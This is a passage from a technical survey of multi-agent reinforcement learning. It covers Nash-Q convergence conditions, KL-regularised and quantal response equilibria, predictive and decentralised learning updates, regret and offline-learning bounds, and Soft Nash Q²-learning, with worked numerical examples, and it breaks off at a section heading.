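A rule for choosing among equilibria would not be enough, because the equilibrium payoff can jump even when the equilibrium is unique. Consider a version of the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
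|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 3.1 |
| Player defects | 3.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Defecting is better by 0.1 whatever the other agent does, so both defect and earn 0.1. If every payoff for defecting falls by 0.2, cooperating becomes better by 0.1 and both earn 3, so the value of the game rises by 2.9 even though payoffs have fallen. During learning, a small error in the Q-values could therefore become a large error in the target.

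Hu and Wellman's convergence theorem excludes such cases. It requires either that every stage game during learning has a joint action that gives both agents their highest payoffs, or that every one has a saddle point, an equilibrium at which neither agent loses if the other deviates. The agents must also use that kind of equilibrium at every update. *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* (2020) shows that under either condition, an agent's stage value cannot rise when its Q-values fall.

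Under these conditions, Nash-Q computes the same values as friend-or-foe Q, so the theorem covers only games in which the simpler method would suffice. If one joint action is best for both agents, the player's equilibrium payoff is the highest entry in its table, which is the friend value. At a saddle point, the player's equilibrium policy guarantees its equilibrium payoff, and no policy can earn more against the opponent's equilibrium policy, so that payoff is the foe value.

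Nash-Q can converge even when the conditions of its convergence theorem don't hold. Hu and Wellman tested it on two grid games whose stage games violated both conditions. It always converged in the game with one equilibrium Q-function and sometimes failed to in the game with three. In both games, agents were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path with Nash-Q than with single-agent Q-learning. Two games are little evidence, but they suggest that having several equilibria hinders convergence more than violating the theorem's conditions does.

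Even correct Q-values may not be enough to find the equilibrium policies. Garrido-Merchán cites a result by Zinkevich and colleagues, who constructed pairs of general-sum games with identical Q-functions but different unique stationary equilibria. No rule that uses only the Q-values can therefore give the right policies for both games in a pair.

### The rules side by side

The last column gives the value of the example matrix, with β_pl = 1 and β_op = −1 for the two soft methods.

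| Method | Stage value | Assumption about the other agent | Work per update | Contraction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, Foe-Q | Best guaranteed payoff | Perfect adversary | Linear programme | Yes | 0.200 |
| Friend-Q | Highest entry | Perfect partner | One pass through the table | Yes | 2 |
| Nash-Q | Payoff at a Nash equilibrium | Has its own rewards and plays the same equilibrium | Equilibrium computation | Not in general | 0.200 |
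| Nested formula | Soft optimum within a soft optimum | Known β_op, replies after seeing the player's action | One pass with exponentials | Yes | −0.394 |
| Regularised equilibrium | Payoff minus information costs | Known β_op, moves simultaneously | Convex programme against an adversary | Yes | 0.220 |

The nested formula takes only slightly more computation than Friend-Q, but it is the only rule in the table that assumes the opponent sees the player's action.

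### What happens as β grows

Although the objective of Grau-Moya and colleagues becomes that of an ordinary zero-sum game as β_pl goes to +∞ and β_op to −∞, their closed-form policies do not solve that game. In the limit, the nested formula becomes

$$V=\max_a\min_o Q(a,o).$$

This is the rule Littman gives for games with alternating turns. In the example, each row has a worst payoff of −1, so the nested value tends to −1, whereas the minimax value is 0.2. Because the rows are tied, the player's policy tends to its uniform reference, (0.5, 0.5). That policy earns 0.5 against column 1 but 0 against column 2, so it guarantees only 0.

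The opponent's formula has the corresponding fault. It values each column at the player's payoff from the best reply, which is 2 for column 1 and 1 for column 2, so in the limit the opponent always chooses column 2. A player that notices this will choose row 2 every time and earn 1. The nested limit is correct only if the stage game has a saddle point in deterministic actions, that is, if the highest row minimum equals the lowest column maximum. With a partner, as both inverse temperatures go to +∞, the nested value tends to the highest entry, as in Friend-Q.

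The regularised equilibrium approaches the Nash equilibrium as β increases. Garrido-Merchán tracks it for the same matrix, with the same β for both agents. The probabilities of row 1 and column 1 are 0.418 and 0.387 at β = 5, and 0.401 and 0.399 at β = 100. Both are 0.4 in the Nash equilibrium.

Exploitability measures how much each policy can lose in the worst case, relative to 0.2. The player's exploitability is 0.2 minus the least it can earn against any opponent, and the opponent's is the most any player can earn against it, minus 0.2.

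| β | Player, regularised equilibrium | Opponent, regularised equilibrium | Player, nested formula | Opponent, nested formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.177 | 0.018 | 0.239 | 0.231 |
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.026 | 0.200 | 0.787 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.200 | 0.800 |

With the nested formula, the opponent becomes easier to exploit as its supposed rationality increases. A designer who raised the size of β_op to make a video game harder could therefore make it easier for a player who learns the pattern. At the regularised equilibrium, exploitability need not fall at every step, as the opponent's figures show, but with uniform reference policies it never exceeds

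$$\frac{\log|A|}{\beta_{pl}}+\frac{\log|O|}{|\beta_{op}|},$$

where |A| and |O| are the numbers of actions. At β = 5 this limit is 0.277, far above the actual figures.

Garrido-Merchán classifies correspondences between game theory and reinforcement learning by strength, as identities, exact reductions backed by a theorem, or analogies that fail under specifiable conditions. By this classification, the nested formula is an exact extension of the one-agent soft value when the agents take turns, but only an analogy when they move simultaneously.

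### What a soft policy gives up and gains

The regularised equilibrium is exploitable at every finite β because each agent gives some probability to poor actions. The soft value does not measure the resulting loss in payoff, since it also includes information costs or entropy bonuses. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a single agent chooses among three actions worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of the best action from 50.6% to 99.3%, but reduces the soft value with an entropy bonus from 1.680 to 1.001. With a KL penalty and a uniform reference instead, the soft value rises from 0.581 to 0.891. Exploitability should therefore be measured with the original payoffs.

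A soft policy responds smoothly to payoffs. If two rows are worth the same and one then improves by 0.01, a perfectly rational player switches to it entirely, while a soft player with β = 1 raises its probability only from 0.5 to 0.5025. This helps during learning, when payoff estimates keep changing. In zero-sum games, the soft equilibrium is also unique, as shown earlier, so two learners can't settle on different equilibria.

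A soft policy can also exploit an opponent's mistakes. In the example, the minimax policy gets 0.2 against every opponent policy, so it gains nothing from those mistakes. Against an opponent known to choose columns at random (β_op = 0), row 1 has an expected payoff of 0.5 and row 2 has an expected payoff of 0. The regularised player with β_pl = 5 then chooses row 1 with probability 0.924 and gets 0.462 on average.

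That gain depends on estimating the opponent correctly. If the opponent is actually a perfect adversary rather than random, it will always choose column 2, and the same policy will yield −0.848. Littman's soccer results show a similar trade-off. The Q-learner trained against random play did best against a random opponent but could not score against its challenger. It had specialised completely in one opponent, whereas an agent with a finite β can specialise partially.

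### General-sum games

A QRE can still be defined when each agent has its own reward and Q-table. It can therefore describe the selfish coin collector from earlier, whose behaviour no value of β_op could reproduce. But the QRE may no longer be unique.

In chicken with β = 1 for both drivers, there is only one QRE, in which each driver swerves with probability 0.571 and earns 4.16 on average. At β = 5 there are three QREs, which give the player average payoffs of 2.03, 4.48 and 6.99, close to the three Nash payoffs. Soft policies alone therefore do not solve the equilibrium selection problem.

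At low β the problem disappears because each agent responds only weakly to the other. When the opponent's probability of swerving changes, the player's changes by at most 3β/4 times as much. Below β = 4/3, the response map is therefore a contraction, and repeated replies lead to a single equilibrium from any starting point. Garrido-Merchán states more generally that the quantal response map is a contraction when β is small enough. The threshold depends on the payoffs and is 0.8 in the zero-sum example, which is consistent with repeated replies failing to settle at β = 1.

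Even a unique QRE does not guarantee that Q-learning converges, because the stage values can still change faster than the payoffs. In the near-dilemma above, the advantage of defecting does not depend on what the other agent does, so each β has only one QRE. When the payoffs for defecting fall by 0.2, each agent's expected payoff rises from 1.48 to 1.53 at β = 1, but from 0.12 to 2.98 at β = 50.

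### Risk-averse quantal equilibrium

Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, add risk aversion to obtain an equilibrium that is always unique and changes smoothly. Each agent imagines that an adversary might replace the other agent's policy π₋ᵢ with some other policy p, at a cost that grows with the distance between them. With payoff matrix R_i, agent i solves

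$$\max_{\pi_i}\Big\{\min_{p}\big[\pi_i^{\top}R_i\,p+D_i(p,\pi_{-i})\big]-\varepsilon_i\,\nu_i(\pi_i)\Big\}.$$

The penalty D_i limits how far the agent imagines the other agent's policy changing, and the term ε_iν_i makes the agent's own policy soft. If D_i were a multiple of the KL divergence, the inner minimum would be the soft value S from the previous section, with the other agent's actual policy in place of its reference policy. A risk-averse quantal equilibrium is a pair of policies that solve both agents' problems at once.

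Including the two imagined adversaries makes this a game with four players. Zhang and Mazumdar assume that it is strongly monotone. Let z list all four policies, and let F(z) list the gradients of the four players' costs with respect to their own policies. Strong monotonicity means that for some α > 0,

$$(z-z')^{\top}\big(F(z)-F(z')\big)\ge\alpha\,\|z-z'\|^2$$

for every pair z and z′. Roughly, the further a set of policies is from the equilibrium, the more strongly the players' incentives push it back. The payoffs cancel out of the left-hand side because each adversary gains what its agent loses. The condition therefore restricts only the penalties, and holds for every payoff matrix if they are strong enough. The equilibrium is then unique, and a small change in the payoffs can move it only a little.

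For repeated play, Zhang and Mazumdar also bound the discount factor:

$$\gamma\le\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+2L\big(\sqrt{|A_1|}+\sqrt{|A_2|}\big)},$$

where L limits how quickly D_i can change. Under this bound, they argue, the Bellman operator is a contraction and Q-learning converges to the equilibrium. (A strict contraction needs a strict inequality.) Their abstract promises convergence for "all infinite-horizon general-sum Markov games", but this refers only to the payoffs, since the discount factor is restricted.

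The theorem's assumptions also contradict each other. It requires D_i to be a metric, which is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, but strong monotonicity requires D_i to be strongly convex in p. For any two different policies, strong convexity makes the distance from their midpoint to each of them less than half the distance between them. These two distances therefore add up to less than the distance between the policies, which violates the triangle inequality.

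The proof can be repaired, because it needs only that D_i changes by at most L times the change in the other agent's policy. Squared Euclidean distance is strongly convex and meets this condition, but the KL divergence does not, because it grows without limit as the other agent's probability for an action goes to zero.

The repaired theorem still covers only agents that discount future rewards heavily. For any non-negative penalty that is zero when p equals the other agent's policy, α can be at most √2 times L. If each agent has two actions, γ can therefore be at most 1/5, which discounts a reward two steps away to at most 4% of its value. Littman's soccer game uses γ = 0.9. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also converge for larger γ, but Zhang and Mazumdar report no experiments that would show this. Their update also applies the exact Bellman operator at every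 step, which requires the transition probabilities, whereas minimax-Q and Nash-Q learn from observed transitions.

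## Learning the regularised equilibrium from samples

A program that computes the regularised equilibrium exactly needs the rewards and transition probabilities, and must solve an optimisation problem for every state in every round. Learning algorithms replace the exact solution with many policy updates that each take little computation, and some also learn the rules of the game from play. The guarantees below are for zero-sum games with a fixed β that, unless stated otherwise, has the same size for both agents, so that β_pl = β and β_op = −β.

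### Why simultaneous updates go in circles

In the multiplicative weights update, each agent computes every action's average payoff against the other's current policy, multiplies the action's probability by the exponential of the learning rate η times that payoff, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The opponent's payoffs are the negative of the player's.

In the running example, the payoffs are (2, −1) in row 1 and (−1, 1) in row 2. The player does better with row 1 if the opponent chooses column 1 more than 40% of the time, and the opponent does better with column 2 if the player chooses row 1 more than 40% of the time. Suppose both probabilities start at 50%. The player moves towards row 1 and the opponent away from column 1. Once column 1 drops below 40%, the player moves away from row 1, and when row 1 drops below 40%, the opponent moves back towards column 1. The policies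 circle the Nash equilibrium, where both probabilities are 40%.

The policies also move farther from the equilibrium as they circle it, because each agent responds to a policy that the other is changing in the same step. Let D be the KL divergence KL(π*‖π) between an agent's equilibrium policy π* and its current policy π, summed over both agents. Near the equilibrium, each step multiplies D by about 1 + 1.44η², which exceeds 1 at every learning rate η.

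With a KL penalty and a uniform reference, each agent first raises its old probabilities to the power 1 − η/β. (A non-uniform reference adds a factor of ρ(a) to the power η/β.) This pulls both policies towards their defaults, so each step multiplies the distance to the regularised equilibrium by about

$$\Big(1-\frac{\eta}{\beta}\Big)^2+1.44\,\eta^2.$$

At β = 1, a learning rate of η = 0.4 reduces the distance by about 40% per step. At η = 1, the update no longer depends on the old policy and reduces to the repeated replies that never settled in this example. As β grows, the pull weakens, so the learning rate has to stay below about 1.4/β and the number of steps grows with β².

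### Forecasting the other agent's next policy

Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, start from an update that no agent can carry out. If each agent could respond to the other's next policy instead of its current one, D would shrink by a factor of 1 − η/β or better at every step, for any η up to β. Their predictive update puts a forecast in place of the unknown next policy. Each agent makes the forecast by taking an ordinary step:

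$$\bar\pi_{pl}(a)\propto\pi_{pl}(a)^{1-\eta/\beta}\exp\Big(\eta\sum_o\pi_{op}(o)\,Q(a,o)\Big),$$

$$\bar\pi_{op}(o)\propto\pi_{op}(o)^{1-\eta/\beta}\exp\Big(-\eta\sum_a\pi_{pl}(a)\,Q(a,o)\Big).$$

Both agents then go back to their old policies and take the step again, this time against the forecasts:

$$\pi_{pl}^{new}(a)\propto\pi_{pl}(a)^{1-\eta/\beta}\exp\Big(\eta\sum_o\bar\pi_{op}(o)\,Q(a,o)\Big),$$

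$$\pi_{op}^{new}(o)\propto\pi_{op}(o)^{1-\eta/\beta}\exp\Big(-\eta\sum_a\bar\pi_{pl}(a)\,Q(a,o)\Big).$$

Methods that evaluate the payoffs a second time in this way are known as extragradient methods. Let ‖Q‖ be the largest payoff in absolute value. Cen, Wei and Chi prove that if η is at most 1/(1/β + 2‖Q‖), the distance after t steps satisfies

$$D_t\le\Big(1-\frac{\eta}{\beta}\Big)^t D_0.$$

This is a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step. It holds for the last iterate (the last policies computed), so the agents do not have to average their policies over the whole run.

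In the example with β = 1, the largest permitted learning rate is 0.2. If both policies start uniform, the forecast probabilities are 0.525 for row 1 and 0.475 for column 1, and the first full step gives 0.519 and 0.469. After ten steps, the probabilities are 0.492 and 0.384, close to the equilibrium values of 0.489 and 0.391.

The limit on η no longer shrinks as β grows, so the number of steps rises in proportion to β instead of β². The table gives the number of steps needed to reduce D a thousandfold in the example. The figures for plain updates are estimates that apply near the equilibrium and assume the best learning rate for each β.

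| β | Plain updates | Predictive update, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 280 |
| 100 | 99,500 | 2,770 |

A second version, the optimistic multiplicative weights update, forecasts from the payoffs against the previous round's forecast, so it needs only one payoff evaluation per step. Its maximum learning rate is lower, at 0.125 in the example with β = 1. Two of these steps guarantee a factor of 0.77, slightly better than the 0.8 guaranteed by one predictive step, which also takes two evaluations.

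The number of actions has little effect on how many steps convergence takes. From a uniform start, D is at most log|A| + log|O|, so raising the number of actions per agent from 2 to 1,000 multiplies this bound by about ten and adds only as many steps as one more decimal place of accuracy would. If the agents have different inverse temperatures, the larger |β| determines the rate of convergence.

The optimistic version also limits an agent's regret whatever its opponent does, where regret is the total penalised payoff the agent loses compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight. With a learning rate of β/(t + 1) at step t, regret over T rounds is at most of order β‖Q‖² log T for large β.

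For a discounted game with many states, Cen, Wei and Chi run the predictive or optimistic update within each round of the usual loop. In every state, they start from uniform policies, run the update for a set number of steps, and set the state's value to the penalised payoff of the resulting pair of policies.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and β ≥ 1, the total number of policy updates is of order (β + log|A|)/(1 − γ)², times a squared logarithm of the accuracy. This count does not depend on the number of states, but every update covers all of them. Raising the discount factor from 0.8 to 0.99 multiplies the count by about 400. In a random game with 100 states, 20 actions per agent and γ = 0.99, the Q-values converged faster at higher temperatures, as the theory predicts. *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) continues this work on entropy-regularised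 games with many states.

These methods require the exact average payoff of each action against the other agent's current policy, but during play an agent sees only one noisy reward, for the action it took.

### Agents that see only their own payoffs

Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, assume that an agent observes the state and its own rewards and nothing else. It need not know that it has an opponent. It stores an estimate q(s,a) for each of its own actions, in place of a table over joint actions, and an estimate v(s) of each state's value. In each round it does the following:

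1. Draw an action a with probability π(a) proportional to exp(βq(s,a)).
2. After the reward r and the next state s′, update the entry for that action:

$$q(s,a)\leftarrow q(s,a)+\min\Big\{1,\frac{\alpha}{\pi(a)}\Big\}\big(r+\gamma v(s')-q(s,a)\big).$$

3. Move v(s) a smaller distance towards Σπ(a)q(s,a).

Dividing the learning rate α by π(a) compensates for the agent trying unlikely actions less often. The slower update of v deals with a harder problem, which is that the stage game keeps changing because an agent's rewards and future values both depend on an opponent that is also learning. If the values change slowly enough, each stage game is almost fixed while the agents adapt to each other, and smoothed replies converge in a fixed zero-sum game.

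The theorem requires that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, and that the learning rates fall at suitable speeds. If β tends to a finite limit, the value estimates end up within a fixed distance of the Nash values. That distance is slightly more than

$$\frac{\log|A|+\log|O|}{\beta}\cdot\frac{3-\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With two actions each and γ = 0.8, this is about 76/β, so the error could be as large as 0.76 even at β = 100. In a simulated game with five states, three actions each and γ = 0.6, the estimates settled close to the Nash values, but the final β was 5,000. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. It also does not show that the estimates converge to the regularised equilibrium described earlier, because the update of v leaves out both agents' information costs.

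*Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives convergence rates for a similar method. In a matrix game, each agent moves its policy a small step towards the Boltzmann policy for its current payoff estimates. The error is measured by the duality gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by switching to its best reply, with information costs included. With learning rates that fall in proportion to 1/k at round k, the gap after K rounds is of order 1/K, so halving it takes about twice as many rounds.

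The constant in this guarantee grows exponentially with β, because at high β an agent may almost never try some actions and so learns almost nothing about them. With two actions and payoffs of at most 1 in size, the analysis guarantees each action a probability of at least 0.119 at β = 1 but only 0.00005 at β = 5. The learning rate for the policy must also be much smaller than the one for the payoff estimates. The permitted ratio is about 1 to 19,000 at β = 1 and below 10⁻¹⁵ at β = 5, which is too small for any real learner to use. The theorem establishes how the error depends on the number of rounds, but it is of little help in choosing learning rates at high β.

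### Why the KL term permits faster rates

The 1/K rate is unusually fast because, with a KL penalty, the payoff loss is proportional to the square of the estimation error. Averaging n noisy observations leaves an error of order 1/√n, and without the penalty, a policy based on the average would normally lose payoff at that same rate.

Take a single state and suppose that each entry of an estimated payoff matrix is within δ of the truth. The agents compute the regularised equilibrium of the estimated matrix and play it in the real game. Two lemmas in *Beyond Pessimism* (2026), a paper on learning KL-regularised games from fixed data, allow us to bound the duality gap. By the first, the payoff an agent loses by not playing its best reply is a KL divergence, as in the one-agent case. The loss is

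$$\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{best reply}).$$

Both policies in this expression are Boltzmann policies against the same opponent. The agent's policy uses the estimated payoffs and the best reply uses the true ones, so their exponents differ by at most βδ. By the second lemma, the KL divergence between two Boltzmann policies is at most half the square of the largest difference in their exponents. Each agent therefore loses at most

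$$\frac1\beta\cdot\frac{(\beta\delta)^2}{2}=\frac{\beta\delta^2}{2},$$

and the duality gap is at most βδ². Without the penalty, the corresponding bound is 2δ.

For β = 5 and δ = 0.1, the two bounds are 0.05 and 0.2. With a hundred times as much data, δ falls to 0.01 and the bounds fall to 0.0005 and 0.02. The first bound shrinks faster because the penalised payoff has a rounded peak, so a policy slightly off the peak loses very little. The ordinary payoff is linear, so a small estimation error can make an agent switch entirely to the wrong action.

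The bound of 2δ also holds with the penalty, so the quadratic bound improves on it only when δ is below 2/β. The larger β is, the more data the agents need before the curvature improves the bound.

### Exploring an unknown game

When a single program controls both agents, it can choose which joint actions to try. Two recent methods assume that each payoff is a linear function of d known features of the joint action, and that the program observes a noisy payoff for each joint action it tries. Both measure performance by regret, which in this setting is the sum of the policies' duality gaps over T rounds.

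Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivize without Bonus*, fit a payoff matrix to the data but bias the fit towards matrices in which the agents would gain more by abandoning the current equilibrium. Each agent then plays its best reply to the other's current policy under this matrix, which produces data where the current equilibrium is most in doubt. Regret is at most of order d√T, up to logarithms, for every value of β. The KL term speeds up only the computation, by giving best replies a closed form and making the equilibrium solver converge linearly.

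Nayak, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games*, exploit the curvature. Their algorithm for matrix games repeats four steps:

1. Fit a payoff matrix to all the data by least squares, and compute its regularised equilibrium.
2. For the player, raise each entry by a bonus that is larger where data are scarce. For the opponent, lower it by the same amount.
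3. Compute each agent's best reply to the other's equilibrium policy under its own optimistic matrix.
4. Draw one joint action from each pairing of a best reply with the other agent's equilibrium policy, and record the payoffs.

Up to constants, and some logarithms in the first term, the regret is at most

$$\min\big\{d\sqrt{T},\ \beta d^2\log^2T\big\}.$$

The second term, which is logarithmic in T, grows much more slowly than the first, but it may take a long time to become the smaller one. If each entry of a two-by-two matrix has its own feature, then d = 4. If we ignore the constants, the second term becomes smaller after roughly half a million rounds at β = 1 and over 200 million at β = 10.

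For games with H steps, Nayak and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in the features. The bounds become d^(3/2)H³√T and βd³H⁷log²T. With ten steps, H⁷ is ten million, so the logarithmic bound is mainly of theoretical interest here. The algorithm needs a larger bonus because the usual one does not cover the error in the least-squares estimate that sets the equilibrium policies.

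Single-agent results came first. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) obtained logarithmic regret by using the closed form of the optimal policy. An equilibrium has no closed form, but each agent's best reply to a fixed opponent does, so the game algorithm collects its data from best replies. For one agent choosing among K actions with noisy rewards, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues) proved a regret bound of order βK log²T, which is again proportional to β.

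The √T bound for the 2025 method of Yang and colleagues is an upper limit that a sharper analysis might lower, so none of this shows that the method learns more slowly in practice.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Sometimes the agents must learn from only a record of past play. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, work backwards from the last step of the game. At each step they fit Q-values to the recorded rewards plus the estimated values of the next states, solve for the regularised equilibrium of the fitted stage game, and use its value in the target for the step before. With n recorded games, the duality gap is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier methods for multi-step games, which had no KL term, achieved 1/√n.

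The guarantee requires data covering the situations that arise when one agent keeps to its equilibrium policy and the other deviates in any way, a condition known as unilateral concentrability. Data from two experts playing each other might not meet this condition, because experts rarely make the deviations whose consequences the learner has to know. The class of functions used for fitting must also be able to represent every target the algorithm produces.

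Earlier methods lower the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data, so that a lucky observation does not mislead the agent. Claire Chen and colleagues argue that the KL term makes this correction unnecessary, because an action with almost no probability under the reference policy gets almost none under the learned one, whatever its estimated value. That is true only for moderate β. Suppose an action has probability 0.01 under the reference and the agent wrongly believes that it is worth 2 more than the only alternative. The learned policy gives it probability 0.07 at β = 1, but over 0.99 at β = 5. A uniform reference gives no protection at any β, since it does not distinguish common actions from rare ones. The guarantee therefore seems to depend largely on the assumption about coverage.

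Solving every stage game exactly may take too long, so a second algorithm has the agents play each other in the fitted game, using multiplicative updates like those described above. After T updates, the last policies have the same statistical error of order 1/n, plus an optimisation error of order 1/√T. The one-state calculation suggests that the constant in the 1/n rate should grow with β, so the advantage would shrink as the agents approach perfect rationality.

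### From the regularised game to Nash play

A small duality gap in the regularised game does not imply a small one in the original game. With uniform reference policies, removing the information costs can increase the gap by as much as (log|A| + log|O|)/β, the limit on exploitability given earlier. Raising β lowers this limit but makes the regularised game harder to learn.

In the one-state calculation, the gap in the original game is at most

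$$\beta\delta^2+\frac{\log|A|+\log|O|}{\beta}.$$

The best choice of β makes this 2δ√(log|A| + log|O|), which is again proportional to δ. When each player has two actions, it is 2.35δ, slightly worse than the 2δ achievable without a KL term. The fast statistical rates therefore help someone who wants boundedly rational play at a given β, but this route does not extend that benefit to Nash play.

The table compares the computation or data needed to reach a duality gap of ε in each game, omitting constants and, in most entries, logarithms.

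| Information | Regularised game, fixed β | Original game |
|---|---|---|
| Exact average payoffs, one state | β log(1/ε) updates | 1/ε updates |
| Own payoffs only, one state | 1/ε rounds, times a constant exponential in β | 1/ε⁸ rounds |
| Online exploration, one state | βd²/ε samples | d²/ε² samples |
| Fixed dataset | 1/ε recorded games | 1/ε² recorded games |

For agents with exact average payoffs, Cen, Wei and Chi set β to 4(log|A| + log|O|)/ε, which is 55 for two actions each and a gap ε of 0.1. According to Tsuchiya's *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*, optimistic multiplicative weights without a KL term already keep the two agents' total regret below a constant of order log(|A||O|), however long they play, so their average policies approach Nash play at a rate of 1/T. The KL term adds a guarantee for the last policies that, unlike earlier guarantees of this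 kind, does not require a unique Nash equilibrium.

The step to Nash play is much harder for agents that see only their own payoffs. At β = 55, the guaranteed probability of each action would be around e⁻¹¹⁰. Zaiwei Chen and colleagues avoid the resulting exponential growth in the number of rounds by adding explicit exploration. The number of rounds then scales as 1/ε⁸, as shown in the table, so halving the gap takes 256 times as many. They prove the same dependence on ε for games with many states. Cai, Luo and colleagues reached an equivalent rate for matrix games by a different method in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, and later work on such methods has reduced the exponent to 4.

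Ma extends the last-iterate guarantee for Nash play to the wider class of zero-sum games mentioned earlier, in which agents in a network interact in pairs. Only agents connected to everyone else can influence the transitions. Each agent keeps a separate value estimate for each neighbour and applies the optimistic update to its own policy, revising values and policies together in a single loop. With N agents, H steps and at most A actions each, the last policies are within ε of a Nash equilibrium after about N²H³ log A/ε iterations.

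The proof bounds the distance of the policies from the QRE, then adds the error due to the entropy term, which is small because the temperature is proportional to ε. All agents must know the full rules of the game and reveal their policies after every update, so the result concerns computation, not learning from samples. The game must also have a fixed last step, since finding stationary equilibria in the discounted version of these games is PPAD-hard.

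## Changing the temperature during training to approach Nash play

Soft policies take little computation and change smoothly with the payoffs, which makes them useful during training even when the goal is Nash play. In that case, the KL penalty must lose its effect by the end of training. One can either raise β until the penalty is negligible, or keep β fixed and move the reference policy so that the penalty no longer pulls the agents back to their original defaults.

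### Moving the reference

In the running example, the payoffs are (2, −1) in row 1 and (−1, 1) in row 2. At β = 1 with uniform references, longer training takes the agents no further than the regularised equilibrium, which is round 1 in the table below. The agents could instead adopt the equilibrium policies as their new references, solve the game again at β = 1, and keep repeating these two steps.

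| Round | Row 1 | Column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.354 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.366 |
| 4 | 0.379 | 0.391 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.407 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.409 |

The policies spiral towards the Nash equilibrium, where both probabilities are 0.4. Near the equilibrium, each round cuts the remaining distance by about 36%.

A short calculation shows why. Let π and μ be the two agents' references, π′ and μ′ the regularised equilibrium they lead to, and π* and μ* the Nash policies. D is the summed KL divergence from the previous section, measured here from the Nash policies. The Boltzmann formula says that log π′ − log π equals βQμ′ minus a constant. Multiplying by π* − π′, summing over the actions, and adding the matching expression for the opponent gives

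$$D_{old}-D_{new}=\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(\mu'\|\mu)+\beta\big(\pi^{*\top}Q\mu'-\pi'^{\top}Q\mu^{*}\big).$$

The last bracket is never negative, because π* earns at least the value of the game against any opponent, and no policy earns more than that value against μ*. So D falls in every round where the policies change.

When the reference policy is updated after each round, k rounds have the same effect for a single agent as multiplying β by k. With payoffs of 1 and 0 and β = 2, the agent takes the better action with probability 0.881 after one round, 0.982 after two and 0.998 after three. β then limits how far the policy can move in one round and no longer measures how rational the agent is, so a designer who wants a weak opponent needs to keep the reference fixed.

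The agents have to come close to each regularised equilibrium before the reference moves. If the reference moves after every update, the penalised update becomes the plain multiplicative weights update, which spirals outwards in this example. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) uses Regularised Nash Dynamics, which avoids this by resetting the reference only periodically. The method subtracts the KL penalty from the shared payoff, which keeps the game zero-sum. Holeček and Lisý report that it provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, including in games with hidden information.

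Moving the reference can also save computation. With uniform references, reducing both agents' exploitability to 0.002 in the example requires β = 100, and at that β the predictive update described earlier needs 2,770 steps to guarantee a thousandfold reduction in D. About a dozen rounds at β = 1 reach the same exploitability in roughly 370 steps, at 31 steps a round.

### Soft Nash Q²-learning

Guan and colleagues change both the reference and β. Their algorithm, Soft Nash Q²-learning, is meant to reach Nash play while solving far fewer linear programmes than minimax-Q. It keeps two Q-tables, an ordinary one and a soft one that includes the KL penalties, and works as follows:

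1. Draw both agents' actions from the soft policies, which come from the soft table and the current references through the published closed-form formulas.
2. Update the soft table with the nested formula. Update the ordinary table with the average of its own next-state entries under the soft policies, or occasionally with the exact minimax value.
3. After a set number of episodes, solve the linear programmes for the ordinary table and adopt the resulting Nash policies as the new references.
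4. Lower β and the learning rates, and repeat.

The magnitude of β starts at 20 and ends near 0.1. With about ten reference updates, each reduction cuts it by about 41%. The algorithm adjusts the timing by comparing the values of the old and new references in each state. If they agree in enough states, it reduces the magnitude and waits longer before solving the next set of linear programmes. Otherwise, it leaves β unchanged and updates the references sooner.

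Lowering β can bring agents closer to Nash play in this case, even though a low β has so far meant weak play. A low β keeps an agent close to its reference, and the reference here is a Nash policy for the current table.

The nested formula is what makes the lowering necessary. Give both agents in the running example their Nash policies as references. The exact regularised equilibrium is then the Nash equilibrium at every β, because all actions have the same payoff there and neither agent has any reason to leave its reference. The published formulas give something else:

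| Magnitude of β | Row 1, published formula | Row 1, regularised equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.308 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 0.399 | 0.400 |

Raising β would have increased the formula's error. Lowering β removes the error, but it also removes the soft policies' influence, so they matter mainly early in training. By the end, the algorithm is close to minimax-Q with policies that it recomputes only occasionally, so its accuracy comes from the linear programmes.

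Guan and colleagues prove convergence to a Nash equilibrium under "certain regularity assumptions". One of them is that the Nash policies change by at most a constant times the change in the Q-table. No single constant works for all Q-tables. Scaling two matrices with different Nash policies by the same tiny positive number makes the matrices almost identical, but their Nash policies stay as far apart as before. The algorithm starts with every entry at zero, where this problem is worst. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that some assumptions failed at some steps in their experiments, though the algorithm still converged, so the case for the algorithm is mainly empirical.

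### Five games and a strict test

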